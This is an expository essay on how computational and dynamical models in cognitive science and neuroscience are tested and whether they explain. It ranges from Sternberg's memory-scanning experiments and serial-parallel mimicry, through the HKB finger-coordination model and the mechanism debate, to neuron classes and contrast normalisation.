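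Block does not require an intelligent system to process information as we do. If Martians conversed as well as we do by quite different methods, he would count them as intelligent, but they would still be poor models of human conversation. A program can therefore be intelligent without explaining how people think.

Block argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Daniel Dennett's 1978 response to an early version of the argument focused on the machine's size. Newell and Simon had written that an intelligent system has to keep its search for a solution from exploding, because the work can multiply with each further step of a problem. Dennett therefore suggested that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids the explosion. The lookup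 table fails this condition because each extra keystroke makes it 27 times larger.

Block answers that Dennett's condition is about what goes on inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. He also doubts that people meet the condition, since our own methods may lead to a combinatorial explosion too, but one that starts too late for us to notice in an ordinary conversation. The first answer seems decisive against a purely behavioural definition. Dennett's point still holds as a claim about evidence, though. Nothing the size of a head could store the table, so someone who talks sensibly for an hour must be producing their answers some other way.

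Size rules out a lookup table only for large tasks. Many adults probably do answer 7 × 8 by retrieving a stored 56. When several procedures would give the same answers on a small task, psychologists need another way to find out which one a person is using.

### Three ways to search a short list

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, measured how long people took to do a task on which they hardly ever make mistakes. On each trial a student saw between one and six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. A warning signal followed two seconds after the last digit, and then a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not, as quickly as possible without making errors. The eight students whose results Sternberg reported pulled the wrong lever on 1.3 per cent of trials. Any program that performs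 the task correctly will match nearly all of their answers, so we cannot tell from the answers which program is right.

Three programs can do the task. The first uses a lookup table. The order of the digits doesn't matter, and there are 847 different sets of one to six digits, so with ten possible test digits the table needs 8,470 entries, which is tiny by Block's standards. The other two programs compare the test digit with the remembered digits one by one. One stops when it finds a match, while the other always goes through the whole list before answering.

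Let s be the number of digits in the list, c the time for one comparison, and a the time for everything else, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever. If the program can go straight to the right entry in its table, the length of the list makes no difference:

time = a

A search that stops at a match has to check every digit before it can answer "no". For a "yes", the match is equally likely to be in any of the s positions, so the average number of comparisons is (1 + 2 + … + s)/s, which equals (s + 1)/2:

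time for "no" = a + cs

time for "yes" = a + c(s + 1)/2

The search that always runs to the end makes s comparisons in either case:

time for "no" = time for "yes" = a + cs

With comparisons of 38 milliseconds each, the programs make the following predictions for lists that grow from two digits to six:

| Program | Extra time for "no" | Extra time for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 0 ms | 0 ms |
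| Search that stops at a match | 152 ms | 76 ms |
| Search that runs to the end | 152 ms | 152 ms |

The students' average response times rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit. For lists of two to six digits, the slopes for "yes" and "no" answers differed by only about 3 milliseconds per digit, which could easily be due to chance. For one-digit lists, however, "yes" answers were about 50 milliseconds faster than "no" answers. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits for a long run of trials. The slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit, the "yes" and "no" slopes were again similar, and the difference for one-digit lists did not recur.

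Sternberg concluded that people search the whole list even after they have found the digit. He pointed out that this can be faster than stopping at the match if comparisons are fast and checking whether one has produced a match is slow, because a full search needs only one check, at the end.

He also found that the relation between list length and time stayed the same when people had to remember extra items that were irrelevant to the answer, so the slowing does not come simply from having more to remember. Other papers report similar rates. Corbin and Marquer (2008), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, cite a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds per item from Sternberg's 1975 review. Vergauwe and Cowan (2014), in *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures*, found about 35 to 40 milliseconds in four different kinds of short-term memory task. Vergauwe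 and Cowan suggest that people use the same fast retrieval process to search for items and to refresh them to keep from forgetting them.

### Pylyshyn's test of strong equivalence

In *Computation and Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn treated the idea that the mind computes as a literal hypothesis, which researchers should test like any other. For him, a computational model must therefore be strongly equivalent to the person, and reaction times are among the best evidence that it is. The researcher counts the basic steps the program takes on each version of a task and checks whether people are slower on the versions that need more steps. How fast the program runs doesn't matter. Even if it compares two digits in a billionth of a second, it passes this test if its number of comparisons rises with the length of the list as people's reaction times do.

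It is hard to decide what counts as one step. Some computer memories have circuits that can compare an incoming item with all the stored items in a single operation. On such a machine, a program that checks whether a digit is in the list takes one step, however long the list is. So a claim about the procedure people use is incomplete without a claim about which operations are built into them. Pylyshyn called these built-in operations the functional architecture. One of his tests for a built-in operation was whether people's beliefs and goals affect it. If telling people something new changes the process in a way that makes sense given what they were told, they are probably reasoning, and the process is not a built-in operation.

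The architecture is also supposed to be the same for every task. A modeller who explains Sternberg's results with a comparison that takes 38 milliseconds cannot change that time for the next experiment. This constraint makes it much harder to pass the test by adjusting the model, because a program with freely chosen operations could fit almost any set of times.

Besides timing, Dawson (2022) discusses evidence from errors and intermediate states in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*. In the memory task, a program that sometimes confuses digits that sound alike predicts different mistakes from one that confuses digits that look alike. For longer problems, a psychologist can compare the stages the person and the program go through before reaching an answer.

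### Searching everything at once

Reaction times rule out the direct lookup table and count heavily against a serial (one-by-one) search that stops at a match. But the table above doesn't include a parallel search, which compares the test digit with all the remembered digits at the same time.

Sternberg considered parallel search. If every comparison took the same time, they would all finish together and a longer list would add no time. If comparison times vary at random, the person has to wait for the slowest, and the slowest of six is usually slower than the slowest of two. Parallel search can therefore produce rising times too, but each extra digit adds less than the one before. Suppose a comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average and is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has been running. Two comparisons at once then take 57 milliseconds on average, and six take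 about 93. A serial search would take 76 and 228. Sternberg calculated the steepest rise that any parallel search of this type could produce, and his students' times rose more steeply.

That calculation assumes that the comparisons do not slow each other down. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, recounts how he and others showed in the following decade that the result changes without this assumption. If six comparisons share a fixed mental capacity, each might run at a sixth of the speed. All six would then finish after 6 × 38 = 228 milliseconds, the same time a serial search would take. Because all six finish together, "yes" and "no" answers would also take equally long, and we would not need to suppose that people keep searching after a match.

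Townsend thinks that models without random variation are unrealistic, but a parallel search can still mimic a serial one when variation is added. If four comparisons with random finishing times share the capacity, each has a quarter of its normal chance of finishing at any given moment, so the average wait until one of them finishes is still 38 milliseconds. The remaining three then share the capacity, so the average wait for the next is also 38 milliseconds, and the whole search takes 152 milliseconds on average. A serial search whose comparisons vary in the same way has the same average time and the same spread of times. By 1977, Townsend and the psychologist Dirk Vorberg had published general theorems about when serial and parallel models are equivalent.

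A straight rising line therefore shows that people's capacity is limited, but not that they search one item at a time. Sternberg would have learned more from a flat line, which is hard to explain by serial search. Townsend complains that psychologists kept reading rising lines as proof of serial search long after the mathematics was available. Some defended this reading as the simpler assumption. Townsend warns that psychologists who call such results "serial" by convention soon come to believe that they are.

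### Experiments that narrow the choice

Since the trouble comes from changing the number of items, Townsend recommends experiments that change something else. One such experiment keeps two items and makes one or both harder to process. Suppose each item normally takes 100 milliseconds, a difficult version takes 130, and the person can't answer until both are finished. In a serial search, the total rises from 200 to 230 if one item is difficult and to 260 if both are. In a parallel search, it rises from 100 to 130 if one is difficult and stays at 130 if both are, because the delays overlap. If processing times varied randomly, the second delay would add some time, but less than the first. Sharing capacity no longer matters much because the number of items never changes. However, the method depends on finding a change that affects one item without affecting the other.

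Researchers eventually applied this method to memory search by varying how much each word in a list sounded like the test word. They tested five people on lists of two nonsense words. One person's times fitted serial search throughout, and another's fitted parallel search throughout. The other three seemed to search serially when the test word came 0.7 seconds after the list and in parallel when it came after 2 seconds. An average over all five would have looked serial. With so few people the details may not hold up, but there may be no single way that people search short-term memory.

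Another experiment uses displays in which every item is a target. A serial search ends with the first item it examines, so adding targets should not change the response time. In many parallel searches, the response comes as soon as the fastest comparison finishes, so people should respond sooner when there are more targets. White (2026) used this method with written words. Extra targets made people faster at detecting a colour, which rules out the standard serial model for that task. When people had to judge the words' meanings, extra targets slowed them down. That result is consistent with both a serial model and some parallel models with limited capacity, so even a test designed to distinguish serial from parallel search does not always do so.

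Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They advise researchers to consider three other questions alongside whether the search is serial or parallel: when it stops, whether one comparison affects another, and how capacity changes with the load. Sternberg's inference from equal slopes to an exhaustive search shows why, because it is sound if the search is serial but unsafe otherwise.

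### Pictures, descriptions and Anderson's argument

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), the psychologist John R. Anderson argued that the problem goes much further. Psychologists were debating what people have in their heads when they picture something. Some thought it was picture-like, with its parts arranged as they would be in space. Others, including Pylyshyn, thought it was a set of abstract statements, called propositions, of the same kind that store what we learn from sentences.

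In one of the best-known experiments, Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard asked people whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright. This seems to support the view that they used mental pictures, because turning a picture further takes longer. Anderson wrote out a picture model in which a letter is a grid of ones and zeros. The program repeatedly turns the grid by a small angle until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid.

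Anderson then wrote a rival program that describes an R by listing its lines, their lengths, the angles between them, and the angle of the whole letter, without using a picture. To bring the letter upright, the program changes that last angle in small steps. If each step is one degree, a letter tilted by 90 degrees takes 90 steps in both programs. The second program could set the angle to zero in one step, but he argues that changing it slowly is no more arbitrary than rotating a grid slowly, since a program could also turn the grid in one step.

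His general argument needs only a reliable way to translate each picture into a description and back. Call the translation f and the reverse translation f⁻¹, and let T be any operation in the picture theory, such as a small turn. The description theory can then use the operation

T* = f T f⁻¹

which, read from right to left, turns the description into a picture, applies T, and turns the result back into a description. Every step in one theory now has a partner in the other. To match reaction times as well, the description theory must carry out all three parts of T* in the time that the picture theory needs for T. Anderson admits that this is an assumption and says that too little is known about the brain to rule it out.

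He concludes that behavioural experiments can test a representation only together with the processes that use it, and that nobody will find out whether images are pictures or propositions without decisive physiological evidence. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) objects that the theorem does not support this, and that differences between representations can affect performance in ways that experiments would detect.

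Anderson's proof shows that some mimic exists, but it puts no limit on how contrived the mimic may be. Pylyshyn's requirement of a fixed architecture helps rule out contrived mimics. A theory that slows its operations down for tilted letters and speeds them up for another task, always after the results are in, has matched the data without predicting any. Anderson accepts a version of this point. He thinks parsimony and efficiency might show that people represent what they see and words differently, but not what either kind of representation is like. He also denies that his argument makes models untestable. Even if no experiment can separate a model from its equivalents, an experiment can still refute them all together.

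*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that reaction times and verbal reports cannot help anyone choose between computational models unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. On that view, psychologists and neuroscientists have to find the procedure together. Sternberg's experiment suggests that this is too strong as a practical rule, since response times alone were enough to discard direct lookup. The argument is more persuasive about the choice between the procedures that remained.

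### What a working program proves

A program may settle an argument even if nobody can show that it is strongly equivalent to a person. In 1956 Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in symbolic logic. They gave it theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and it proved 38 of the first 52 in the second chapter. This showed that a mechanism could discover a proof, which some people had thought impossible.

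Newell, Shaw and Simon argued in 1958 that a program of this sort is a theory of problem-solving. It specifies exactly which basic operations are used and in what order, and running it shows whether they are sufficient to solve the problem. Many earlier theories of thinking were too vague to test this way. A psychologist could say that people solve problems by "insight" without having to specify the steps involved.

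Block's table would be sufficient as well, if anyone could build it. The Logic Theorist is more informative because it could not succeed by storage or brute force. Newell, Shaw and Simon compared it with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which generates every possible proof, starting with the shortest, until it finds the right one. This would find any proof eventually, but the number of candidates grows too quickly for the method to be practical. The Logic Theorist instead used rules of thumb, such as working backwards from the theorem to something that would imply it. These sometimes failed, but they kept the search small enough for a 1950s computer. The program showed that a modest number of simple operations can find proofs in a reasonable time, so it is at least possible that people find them in a similar way.

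To find out whether a program solves problems the way people do, Newell and Simon needed to compare more than the answers. They gave students a set of rules for changing one logical expression into another and asked them to think aloud while they worked. They then compared what the students said with a printed trace of the steps taken by a newer program, the General Problem Solver. This program compares the current expression with the target expression, picks out a difference, and looks for a rule that would reduce it. If no such rule applies yet, the program works first on the smaller problem of making one apply.

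In one comparison they published in 1961, much of what a student said closely matched the program's trace, including which differences he noticed and which rules he tried. There were also clear mismatches. For example, the student remarked at one point that he should have applied a rule to only one side of the expression, but the program had no way to review its earlier choices. Such mismatches are useful because they reveal something missing from the model that a comparison of final answers would not.

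Thinking aloud works best for steps that last long enough to describe. The students in Sternberg's experiments said that they silently repeated the digits. Sternberg concluded that this repetition probably kept the digits in memory while a separate and much faster process searched them, because people can say digits to themselves at only about a quarter of the speed that the reaction times implied.

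## An equation that predicts finger movements: the demand for a mechanism

A person can wag both index fingers like windscreen wipers, both to the left and then both to the right, or as mirror images, both inwards and then both outwards. Researchers call the first pattern anti-phase, because the same muscles in the two hands take turns, and the mirror pattern in-phase. In experiments first reported in 1981, the psychologist J. A. Scott Kelso asked people to start in the anti-phase pattern and gradually speed up. As Fuchs and Kelso (2009) describe in *Movement Coordination*, the fingers spontaneously switch to the in-phase pattern at a critical pace. If the person then slows down, they stay in-phase, even at paces where they kept up the anti-phase pattern easily before. People who start in-phase do not switch at any pace.

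The critical pace varies from person to person. In *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026) had ten people follow a metronome that rose in steps from one cycle per second to three, and told them to let the pattern change if it started to. Five of the eight people with usable recordings switched, at paces between 1.5 and 2.25 cycles per second. The other three never did, and some participants said they found it hard to let the pattern change.

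Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, described the switch with an equation, now known as the HKB model. Its only variable is the relative phase φ, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. A full cycle is 360 degrees, so φ is 0 in the mirror pattern and 180 degrees in the alternating pattern. The equation is

V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

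where a and b are positive numbers, and the ratio b/a falls as the pace rises. V is like the height of a landscape, and φ behaves like a ball that rolls downhill at a speed proportional to the slope:

dφ/dt = −dV/dφ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

At 180 degrees both sines are zero, so the ball stays there as long as nothing disturbs it. Whether it is resting in a valley or balancing on a hilltop depends on the curvature of the landscape:

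d²V/dφ² = a cos φ + 4b cos 2φ

At 180 degrees, cos φ is −1 and cos 2φ is 1, so the curvature is 4b − a. There is a valley there only if the curvature is positive, which requires b/a to be greater than 1/4. In the mirror pattern, both cosines are 1, so the curvature is 4b + a. This is always positive, so the mirror pattern is stable at every pace.

For example, let a be 1. At a slow pace, with b at 0.5, the landscape has a height of 0.5 at 180 degrees and about 0.62 at 150 degrees, so a ball that strays to 150 rolls back. At a fast pace, with b at 0.2, the heights are 0.8 and about 0.77, so the ball rolls away until it reaches the mirror pattern. If the pace drops again, the valley at 180 degrees reappears, but the ball stays in the deeper valley it has already reached.

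### Predictions about knocks, wobbles and handles

Haken, Kelso and Bunz designed the equation to produce the switch, so the fact that it does is not evidence for it. Fuchs and Kelso acknowledge this and base their case on predictions later derived from the equation.

Suppose something knocks the fingers slightly out of the alternating pattern. If a is 1 and k stands for b/a, the deviation shrinks as e^(−(4k − 1)t), so it falls to about 37 per cent of its original size in 1/(4k − 1) units of time. That is one unit when k is 0.5, five when k is 0.3, and twenty-five when k is 0.26. People should therefore recover from a knock more and more slowly as they approach the critical pace.

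Their movements should also become more erratic. Everyone's movements vary randomly, and a random push carries a ball further in a shallow valley than in a steep one. If the pushes stay equally strong, the typical deviation should grow by a factor of about 2.2 as k falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The hump between the two valleys also shrinks, from 0.25 units above the alternating valley to less than 0.02, so a random push should sometimes cause a switch before they reach the critical pace.

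Experimenters tested the first prediction by disturbing people's movements at different paces and timing how long they took to recover. Fuchs and Kelso report that the results agreed closely with the theory, and that the larger fluctuations and early switches appeared too. Kelso and his collaborators ran most of these tests, but the results still count against the rival idea that the brain stores a separate program for each pattern and switches programs at a certain speed. That idea gives no reason to expect slow recovery just before the switch.

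Theorists also apply the equation to limbs with different natural rhythms, such as an arm and a leg, by adding a constant, δω, to dφ/dt to represent the difference. When the difference is small, this shifts the mirror pattern by δω/(4k + 1) and the alternating pattern by δω/(4k − 1). If δω is 0.3 and k is 0.5, the shifts are about 6 and 17 degrees, so the mismatch should disturb alternation more. Experiments with arms and legs agreed with the extended model.

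Intentions are harder for the model to accommodate. When Dechaux and colleagues told people to hold on to the alternating pattern, three of the five who had switched avoided switching, and the other two switched later. They represent the effort to hold on by a term that adds an amount c to the curvature at 180 degrees. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the curvature is −0.2, and a c of 0.3 raises it to 0.1 and turns the hilltop back into a valley. But people who held on at fast paces also wobbled more than this term predicts, so the researchers concluded that the effort also increases the random pushes. The model does not specify what c stands for in a person, and researchers estimate its effect from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

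A more serious failure came in 2000, when Richard Carson and colleagues asked people to twist both forearms back and forth while holding handles whose axes of rotation could each be set above or below the hand. When both axes were on the same side, alternation gave way to the mirror pattern as usual, but when one was above and the other below, the mirror pattern gave way to alternation, which the 1985 equation cannot produce. Armin Fuchs and Viktor Jirsa repaired the equation by multiplying a by 1 − 2σ, where σ runs from 0 for matching axes to 1 for opposite ones. At σ = 0.5 the first term disappears, and the model predicts that the two patterns will be equally stable at every pace. Carson's group later found evidence for this new prediction, but the repair that produced it was made only after an experiment had shown that the position of the axes mattered.

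### Kaplan and Craver's requirement

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011), the HKB model is a central example of a model that describes a phenomenon without explaining it. Kaplan and Craver judge it by their model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, which has two parts. In a successful explanatory model in cognitive and systems neuroscience:

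- (a) the model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of whichever mechanism produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon; and
- (b) the dependencies that the model posits among these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components, which may be quantifiable.

According to a passage by Kaplan that Ross (2015) quotes in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, a model can meet the requirement with just one variable that corresponds to a component and one dependency that corresponds to a causal relation between components. The equation for φ doesn't meet even that requirement, because φ is a relation between two movements and b/a stands for the pace, and neither is a part of the body or something that a part does.

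Craver thinks that such a model can answer some questions about how things might have been different, because it summarises a regular pattern, but that an explanation would also show why the pattern holds and therefore when it would break down. Carson's handles illustrate this complaint. Nothing in the 1985 equation could have predicted that moving an axis would reverse the switch, though a theory of how muscles and nerves produce the two patterns might have.

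Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, limit what the requirement is meant to rule out. In their example, Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why the balloon popped, because heating it was a cause. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated. It only restates that question in mathematical terms, and the answer has to mention molecules. 3M applies to the second sort of question. By the same reasoning, the HKB model explains why a person's fingers switched when the metronome sped up, but not why human fingers have a critical pace at all. This seems the fairest verdict on the equation, and it means that the word "redescription" understates what the model explains.

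Critics also accused Kaplan and Craver of believing that every added detail improves an explanation. The accusation had some basis, since Kaplan wrote in 2011 that adding mechanistically relevant details improves an explanation. Craver denies holding that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that he accepted in 2006 that scientists often leave details out for good practical reasons. In 2020 he and Kaplan argued that only the relevant details count. Siegel and Craver add that 3M only separates models that reveal something about a mechanism from models that reveal nothing, and does not rank the informative ones by how much detail they include.

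### The nerve impulse before ion channels

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, published in 1952, show how a model can be partly about a mechanism that nobody has yet seen. They worked with the giant nerve fibre of the squid, and wrote the electric current through its membrane as

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − E_K) + g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) + g_L(V − E_L)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other terms stand for the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current. Each g is the maximum conductance for that current, or how easily it can flow at most, and each E is the voltage at which it stops. The quantities n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 as the voltage changes. When n is 0.5, for example, n⁴ is about 0.06, so the potassium conductance is about 6 per cent of its maximum.

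Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these quantities to experiments in which they held the voltage fixed. The equations then predicted the shape of a free-running impulse and its speed along the fibre, which they put at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2. Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen n⁴ by imagining that four particles must all be in the right place before potassium can pass, but they warned that the success of the equations was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism". In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded currents through single ion channels. In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group published the structure of a potassium channel, in which four identical subunits surround a pore.

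Philosophers still disagree about what the equations explained in 1952. Craver thinks they were only a sketch of a mechanism. But Arnon Levy thinks that leaving out the molecular detail was their main strength, and Marcel Weber thinks that the explanation comes from physical laws such as Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage.

If g_Na is set to zero, the equations produce no impulse. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops the impulse in real nerves by blocking sodium channels. The equations therefore correctly predicted the effect of blocking a part before anyone knew what the part was made of. They could not predict the effect of altering one of the potassium channel's subunits, because none of their terms represents a subunit. The equation for φ has no term like g_Na that an experimenter could set to zero by blocking something in the body.

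### Explanation by law

Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein reject the demand for a mechanism. In 2008 they argued that a model explains a phenomenon if it accurately describes what we observe and predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. In 2011 Nigel Stepp, Chemero and Michael Turvey compared dynamical explanations with explanation by laws of nature, in which scientists show that a general principle and the conditions at the time gave reason to expect an event. Newton explained the motion of the moon in this way without describing any mechanism for gravity.

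The HKB model is as general as one would want a law to be. Versions of it describe an arm moving with a leg, a finger moving with a metronome, and two people moving their limbs while watching each other. No nerve connects the two people, so what these cases have in common cannot be a particular piece of anatomy. An explanation of the switch based entirely on the wiring between the two halves of one brain would leave out what the cases share.

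Gervais notes that Kaplan and Craver use "predictivism" for the view that prediction is enough for explanation. The pace is a cause of the switch, so the example of the barometer and the storm doesn't count against the HKB model. If the experimenter stops the metronome from speeding up, the fingers usually go on alternating. If she knocks a finger, the model predicts roughly how long the recovery will take.

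All these interventions act on the task or on the movement as a whole. *Multistability and metastability* describes an intervention on the brain itself, in which Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues triggered a switch by briefly stimulating movement-planning areas with a magnetic field. The equation predicts that a strong enough push can move φ from one valley to the other, but it does not contain the information about the brain that the experimenters needed to decide where to stimulate.

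Defenders can point out that the HKB model also has a version with parts in it. Each finger is an oscillator with its own equation, and further terms describe how each finger's movement affects the other's. The numbers in the landscape then follow from the size of the movements, r:

a = −α − 2βr²

b = βr²/2

α and β set the influence between the fingers. With the values that Fuchs and Kelso use in a simulation, α = −0.2 and β = 0.2, the ratio b/a is 0.375 when r² is 0.3 and about 0.17 when r² is 0.2. People make smaller movements as they speed up, so this version offers a reason why the ratio falls. It also implies that smaller movements should destabilise alternation even if the pace stays the same.

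Taken literally, Kaplan's minimal reading of 3M arguably allows the finger version, since fingers are parts and they influence each other. But the case is weak because theorists chose the form of this influence to give the right result, without evidence that nerves work that way. Fuchs and Kelso write that several different forms would produce the right equation for φ, and that none is very intuitive. If a surgeon cut one of the pathways between the two halves of the brain, we could not work out from the equations how α and β should change.

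The law's range is also a problem. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, observes that the equation applies to index fingers because they behave as coupled oscillators, but that it provides no way to find out which other systems do. Kaplan has pointed out that it does not apply to human walking. When a walker speeds up, her legs keep alternating, and she breaks into a run instead of hopping with both feet together. A mechanism for finger movements might explain why legs are different, whereas under the law alone they are an unexplained exception.

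### Whether Kelso went looking for a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver also argued that the model's inventors had come to share their view. They cited a 1998 model by Jirsa, Fuchs and Kelso that connects the switch between patterns to the activity of neural populations in the cortex. In *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science* (2014), Lamb and Chemero call this the "Scott Freaking Kelso Argument", which holds that if even Scott Kelso wants a mechanism, nobody else should settle for less. They compare it to a false report that Richard Dawkins has accepted Jesus as his saviour, which would be rhetorically powerful but prove nothing about religion.

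The newer model treats the cortex as a continuous sheet through which waves of activity spread. Some areas connect the sheet to the rest of the nervous system. One receives the sound of the metronome, another drives the fingers, and a third receives signals from their movement. Lamb and Chemero deny that these areas are the parts of a mechanism. They define a mechanism as having separable components whose interactions are linear or nearly so, meaning that their effects more or less add up. In the cortical model, each area's behaviour depends on the others at least as much as on itself, and the pattern of the whole sheet constrains what each area does.

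Lamb and Chemero are right that Kelso's research interests don't settle any question about explanation. But their definition of a mechanism is much narrower than Kaplan and Craver's, which requires only parts, activities and organisation. Watt's governor would fail Lamb and Chemero's test because its arms and engine affect each other continuously, yet engineers explain it by its parts. Whether or not we call the cortical model a mechanism, a modeller can use it to calculate how the movements should change if the signal from the moving finger is weakened or the area that receives the metronome's sound is shifted. The equation for φ cannot express either change. If the sheet represents the cortex well, these calculations predict the effects of changing those parts of a brain.

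Zednik argues that philosophers have misjudged dynamical models in general because they took the HKB model as typical. He contrasts it with a model by Esther Thelen and colleagues of a mistake infants make. When someone repeatedly hides a toy in one place and then hides it in another, infants often reach for the old place. The model has separate terms for what the infant sees and for the memory of earlier reaches, and these compete to determine the direction of the next reach. Infants who have reached for the old place fewer times should therefore be less prone to the mistake. Zednik's other example is Randall Beer's analysis of a simulated creature that tells objects apart by shape. The working parts in that analysis include the creature's body and surroundings as well as its artificial neurons.

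Zednik concludes that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, including mechanisms whose parts continuously affect one another, while Kelso's explanation of finger movements relies on a law. Kaplan went further in 2015, arguing that dynamical models explain only when they describe how a mechanism's activities unfold in time. On both views, equations can describe mechanisms. Thelen's equations are of the same general kind as Kelso's, but they have terms for things inside the infant that an experimenter can try to change.

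### Why different neurons behave alike

The best case against 3M comes from a different question. In 1948, four years before the equations for the nerve impulse, Hodgkin injected currents into single nerve cells from crabs and sorted the cells by how they responded. Class I neurons fire very slowly when the current is just strong enough to trigger them, and faster as it increases. Class II neurons start firing at a fairly high rate, which changes little as the current increases. Class III neurons cannot keep firing.

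Researchers have since found class I behaviour in rat brains, in crustaceans and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells are built very differently. Biologists know of more than a hundred types of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel. Ross asks why such different cells behave alike. Listing the channels in one neuron cannot explain this, because other neurons behave the same way with different channels.

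Mathematicians can simplify detailed models of these neurons step by step. For example, some quantities change so fast that the modeller can replace them with the values that they quickly approach. The simplified models of class I neurons all turn out to start firing in the same manner: the resting state lies on a closed loop, and when the input grows large enough this state disappears and the neuron goes round the loop again and again. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that every model with this property can be transformed into a single equation:

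θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

θ is the neuron's position on the loop, which it completes once per impulse, θ′ is the rate at which θ changes, and r represents the input. If r is negative, θ comes to a stop and the neuron rests. If r is positive, θ never stops, and working out the time for one circuit gives a firing rate of √r/π in the model's units. An r of 0.01 gives a rate of about 0.03, and an r of 0.04 gives about 0.06. Just above zero the rate is as slow as we like, which is Hodgkin's class I.

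The equation fails 3M because θ stands for the state of the whole neuron and the experimenter supplies r from outside. Ross argues that we can still explain the shared behaviour by proving that all the detailed models reduce to the same equation, because the proof shows that their differences do not affect this behaviour. The philosopher Robert Batterman calls explanations of this type minimal model explanations. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) raises a related difficulty for 3M from computational neuroscience. Kaplan and Craver wrote in 2011 that finding a similar pattern in other systems does nothing to explain the original phenomenon. Ross replies that in this case the similarity is the phenomenon to be explained.

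That reply is convincing, and Craver and Kaplan's later position gives them less reason to object to it. If a difference between two potassium channels has no effect on whether a neuron belongs to class I, it is irrelevant, and a good explanation of class I behaviour should omit it. They can still argue that the equation for θ describes what these neurons do but not how they do it. Ross agrees that the equation alone might only describe or predict, so she counts the simplifying steps as part of the explanation.

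Those steps begin with models that do have terms for ions and membranes. Suppose a geneticist replaces one potassium channel in a class I neuron with another. Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem guarantees that the cell will remain in class I as long as its resting state still disappears in the same way. To find out whether the resting state does, she has to change the term for that channel in the detailed model and redo the calculation.

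## Contrast normalisation in vision: explaining by leaving detail out

Class I neurons behave alike although they contain different channels. Similarly, on a larger scale, several brain areas in animals as different as flies and monkeys seem to carry out the same calculation with different biological parts. Neuroscientists originally identified this calculation in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

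Many neurons there respond to bars or stripes at a particular angle. One neuron may fire rapidly when the animal sees vertical stripes and hardly at all when it sees horizontal ones. On the simplest account, the neuron just adds up signals from the light and dark parts of the image. Doubling the contrast of vertical stripes (the difference between their light and dark parts) should then double its response, and laying horizontal stripes over them should change nothing. Neither happens. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that the neurons inhibit one another, which in effect divides each neuron's response by the activity of the group:

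R = γDⁿ / (σⁿ + ΣDₖⁿ)

R is the neuron's response. D is its own drive, the excitation it receives from the pattern, and ΣDₖⁿ adds up the drives of a pool of neurons that includes its neighbours. γ sets the highest possible response, and the constant σ sets how strong a pattern must be before the response starts to level off. In the primary visual cortex, the exponent n is about 2 on average.

For vertical stripes alone, the drive and the pool both grow with the contrast c, so the formula becomes R = γc²/(σ² + c²). Horizontal stripes with contrast m do not drive this neuron, but they do drive some of its neighbours, which adds m² to the bottom line. If γ is 60 impulses per second and σ is 10 per cent contrast, the neuron responds as follows:

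| Contrast of vertical stripes | Vertical stripes alone | With horizontal stripes at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 per second | 3 per second |
| 10% | 30 | 10 |
| 20% | 48 | 27 |
| 40% | 56 | 46 |
| 80% | 59 | 56 |

When the vertical stripes are shown alone, the first doubling of their contrast more than doubles the response, but the last doubling adds only 3 impulses per second. Adding the horizontal stripes cuts the response by three quarters when the vertical stripes are faintest, but makes little difference when the vertical stripes are strong.

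A neuron's response might also level off because the neuron can't fire any faster. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers used stripes at an angle to which the neuron responds only weakly. If such stripes never produce more than 20 impulses per second, the formula gives 10 at 10 per cent contrast, 16 at 20 per cent and 19 at 40 per cent. The response levels off over the same contrasts as before, although the neuron could fire three times as fast. Recordings show this pattern, which a limit on firing would not produce.

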